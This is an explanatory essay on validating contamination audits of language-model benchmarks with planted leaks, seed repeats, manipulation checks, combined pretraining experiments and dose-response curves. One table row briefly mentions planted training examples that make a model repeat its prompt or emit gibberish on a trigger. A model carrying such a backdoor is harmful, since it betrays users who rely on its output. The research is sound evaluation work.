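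The simulations alone would have suggested that an audit of 200 questions could reliably detect a 25-point leak. By training on the questions, Opoku and Banahene found that the audit measures dependence on their exact wording, which is narrower than contamination. The ten null results are evidence that the five models do not depend heavily on that wording, but the models may still have trained on the questions.

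### Repeating the control with new seeds

Opoku and Banahene first trained each model once, then repeated the control with three more training seeds per model, for twelve new runs. Before these runs, they fixed the seeds and committed to reporting every result. The averages in the table include the new runs.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show the risk of relying on one run. The leak's effect on unseen rewrites was 17.5, 5.5, 17.0 and 21.5 points in the four runs. In the second run, only 26% of the leak's effect carried over to the rewrites, compared with 73% or 74% in each of the others. From that run alone, Opoku and Banahene would have concluded that most of what this model learned was tied to the wording.

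Across all 16 runs, the pooled effect on unseen rewrites has a 95% interval of 12.5 to 26.0 points, so the carry-over is unlikely to be due to chance in training. The extra seeds only moved the estimated share that carries over from 77% to 76%, and they did not narrow its interval. Every run leaked the same 100 questions and compared them with the same 100 others. Adding seeds averages out random variation in training, but reducing the variation that comes from the choice of questions would require more questions.

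### When planting fails

A model may not learn from planted data as the experimenter intended. Opoku and Banahene also leaked 100 ARC questions to StableLM-2-1.6B, and its accuracy on the leaked wording fell by 18 points while accuracy on the other questions rose by 4. They had decided beforehand to judge the audit only if the leak raised accuracy on the leaked wording by at least 5 points relative to the other questions. The relative change was −22 points, so they drew no conclusion about the audit. Without this manipulation check, they might have blamed the audit for missing an effect that the leak had not produced.

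The cause was a mismatch between the training examples and the test. Each leaked example listed the options and ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A". The test showed no letters and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option. Training had mostly taught the model to pick whichever option came first.

When Opoku and Banahene replaced the letter with the text of the correct answer, the effect on the leaked wording became +49 points. The audit would have measured −2 points, because its ARC rewrites keep the options unchanged and the model had memorized the correct options. On versions that also reworded the options, the leak still raised accuracy by 20 points on average over four seeds. A run with the same training but no leaked questions produced differences of at most 2 points, so the further training alone does not explain the effect. Opoku and Banahene's plan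 had ruled out another ARC study after a failure, and they say readers may discount this one.

Unlike a borrowed effect, a planted effect does not need a record of replications, but researchers need to check that the planting worked, using something other than the method under test.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Opoku and Banahene could do many runs because they started from finished models. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, takes far more computation, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into a single pretraining run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. The run took 15 days on eight graphics cards. They compared the model with OLMo-2-1B, which started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order,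 but without the experiments' changes.

Five of the ten experiments repeat published findings, so they serve as a positive control for running all ten together. If the experiments interfered with one another, some of the known effects should have changed or disappeared.

| Published effect | Result in the combined run |
|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data raise the score on those questions, more so with more copies | Same pattern, but smaller effects |
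| A model can complete passages word for word after researchers remove every exact copy from its training data | 74% of passages, against about 40% in the earlier study |
| Planted examples can teach a model to repeat its prompt or write gibberish when it reads a trigger | Both attacks worked in one model, where the earlier study trained a separate model for each |
| Adding a rare token to a text makes it easier to tell that a model trained on that text | Same ranking of token types, although the earlier study did not use pretraining |
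| A model improves on a batch of text just after training on it, then forgets much of the gain | Same pattern, with faster forgetting |

All five effects appeared, but their sizes often differed from those in the original studies. Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce the conclusions rather than the exact figures, because they used a newer model and in some cases different data. A difference in size could therefore come from the new setting or from interference between the experiments.

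The control makes the new results from the same run more credible. For one of them, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with artificial arithmetic problems. Accuracy on new two-step problems was 79%, compared with 16% for OLMo-2-1B. Interference is unlikely to explain a 63-point effect in a run where five other effects remained recognizable. Like Ootani's control, this one gives less support to a new result of one or two points.

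### Do the experiments disturb one another?

Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested directly for interference between experiments. They trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B for 100 more steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the total, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment. If the experiments are independent, adding the data for one should change only its own outcome.

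This test had its own positive control. Earlier work had suggested that some benchmarks overlap, so that training on one raises the score on another. When Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. The test can therefore detect interference of that size, and it found no significant interference among the ten experiments.

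However, the test covers 100 steps, while the full run had 100,000, so it could miss interference that builds up slowly. It also cannot check the experiment on removed passages, because the checkpoint had already trained on those passages many times.

In a more demanding test, reported in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, personal information and test questions in the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. They then trained three more models from scratch, each with only one kind of planted text. Each gave much the same results for its kind of text as the model with all three. The test covers a whole training run, but it requires the extra runs that Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted to avoid. It also can't reveal interference between two texts of the same kind.

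The ten experiments barely affected the model's general ability. The model answered 55.15% of untouched benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for OLMo-2-1B. This is partly because most of the changes were mild. About 70% of the changed tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the training data. Only about 0.55% of the data was text of a different kind or had noise added to it.

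### Choosing the dose

Ootani's known effect was much larger than the shifts at issue in the null results. An experimenter who plants an effect can choose a dose that gives a more suitable size. In the study whose contamination result Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted each test question 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and left 10,000 questions out. These are two of the models' accuracies:

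| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 36 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

A researcher could use four copies in the smaller model to check whether an evaluation can detect an effect of about 6 points. Bordt and colleagues also considered a single copy, but it often changed accuracy by only one or two points, about as much as their margin of error. The lower end of a dose-response curve therefore shows which effects are too small for the experiment to detect.

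Measuring an effect at several doses can also reveal a faulty comparison. In the combined run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted one group of questions early in training and tested the model much later. The effect was still significant for questions with four copies and with 144, but not for questions with intermediate numbers of copies. Four copies of a question should not have a more lasting effect than 36, so Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed in some other way. They could check this by scoring OLMo-2-1B, which never trained on the planted copies, on the same groups. If they had tested only the four-copy dose, the result would have looked like a successful positive control.

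The two studies had different results at the highest dose. Both measure training length against Chinchilla, a rule of thumb that recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues found that even 144 copies gave no remaining advantage after training on a further five times that amount of clean data. In the combined run, an advantage remained. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe this as agreeing with the earlier study, but although the effect faded in both, it disappeared only in the earlier one.

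The effect of a planted text depends on more than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues assigned texts at random to appear between 0 and 256 times, and found that the same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When they planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. A researcher who uses the same number of copies as another study therefore also needs to match the model size, the amount of training data and the timing, or measure again how the effect changes with the number of copies.

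### How far planted cases resemble real ones

Opoku and Banahene describe their leak as "deliberate and concentrated" and say that it does not show how large the effect is in practice. The 100 leaked questions made up at least a tenth of the training examples, and the models were tested immediately afterwards. A real leak during pretraining would usually be far more diluted. Bordt and colleagues estimate that adding 10,000 test questions once to the training data of a 774-million-parameter model changes about 0.003% of the data.

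Later training would also weaken a real leak. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of several benchmarks into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points. The 25-point effect in *CleanScore* may therefore be much larger than the effect of a typical leak.

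In its first run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the questions that Opoku and Banahene had not leaked. Much of its large estimated effect came from the absence of this drop on the leaked questions, so part of that effect may not be a gain.

The share of the effect that carries over to rewrites may also differ in pretraining. Wei and colleagues pretrained a model on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and it failed to answer the original questions. If what a model learns from leaked questions in pretraining is usually tied to their wording, an audit that compares wordings would miss a smaller share of the effect than Opoku and Banahene estimate. But the result depends on the material. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on paraphrased biographies, and it could recall the facts in response to new prompts.

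Wei and colleagues made their planted texts look like ordinary documents, with the same markers before and after. They also removed real documents that matched the planted texts, so that the number of copies would be accurate. The planted texts still differed from ordinary documents in two ways. They were never split across two sequences (the stretches of text that a model processes at one time), as some ordinary documents are in training. Also, no sequence contained more than one planted text, whereas a web page with a copied benchmark could contain many questions side by side.

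The *Hubble* models are public, and some were trained on MMLU and HellaSwag questions at known doses. Opoku and Banahene could write new versions of those questions and run their audit on these models. This would test the audit on leaks that occurred during pretraining, at several doses, without training another model.
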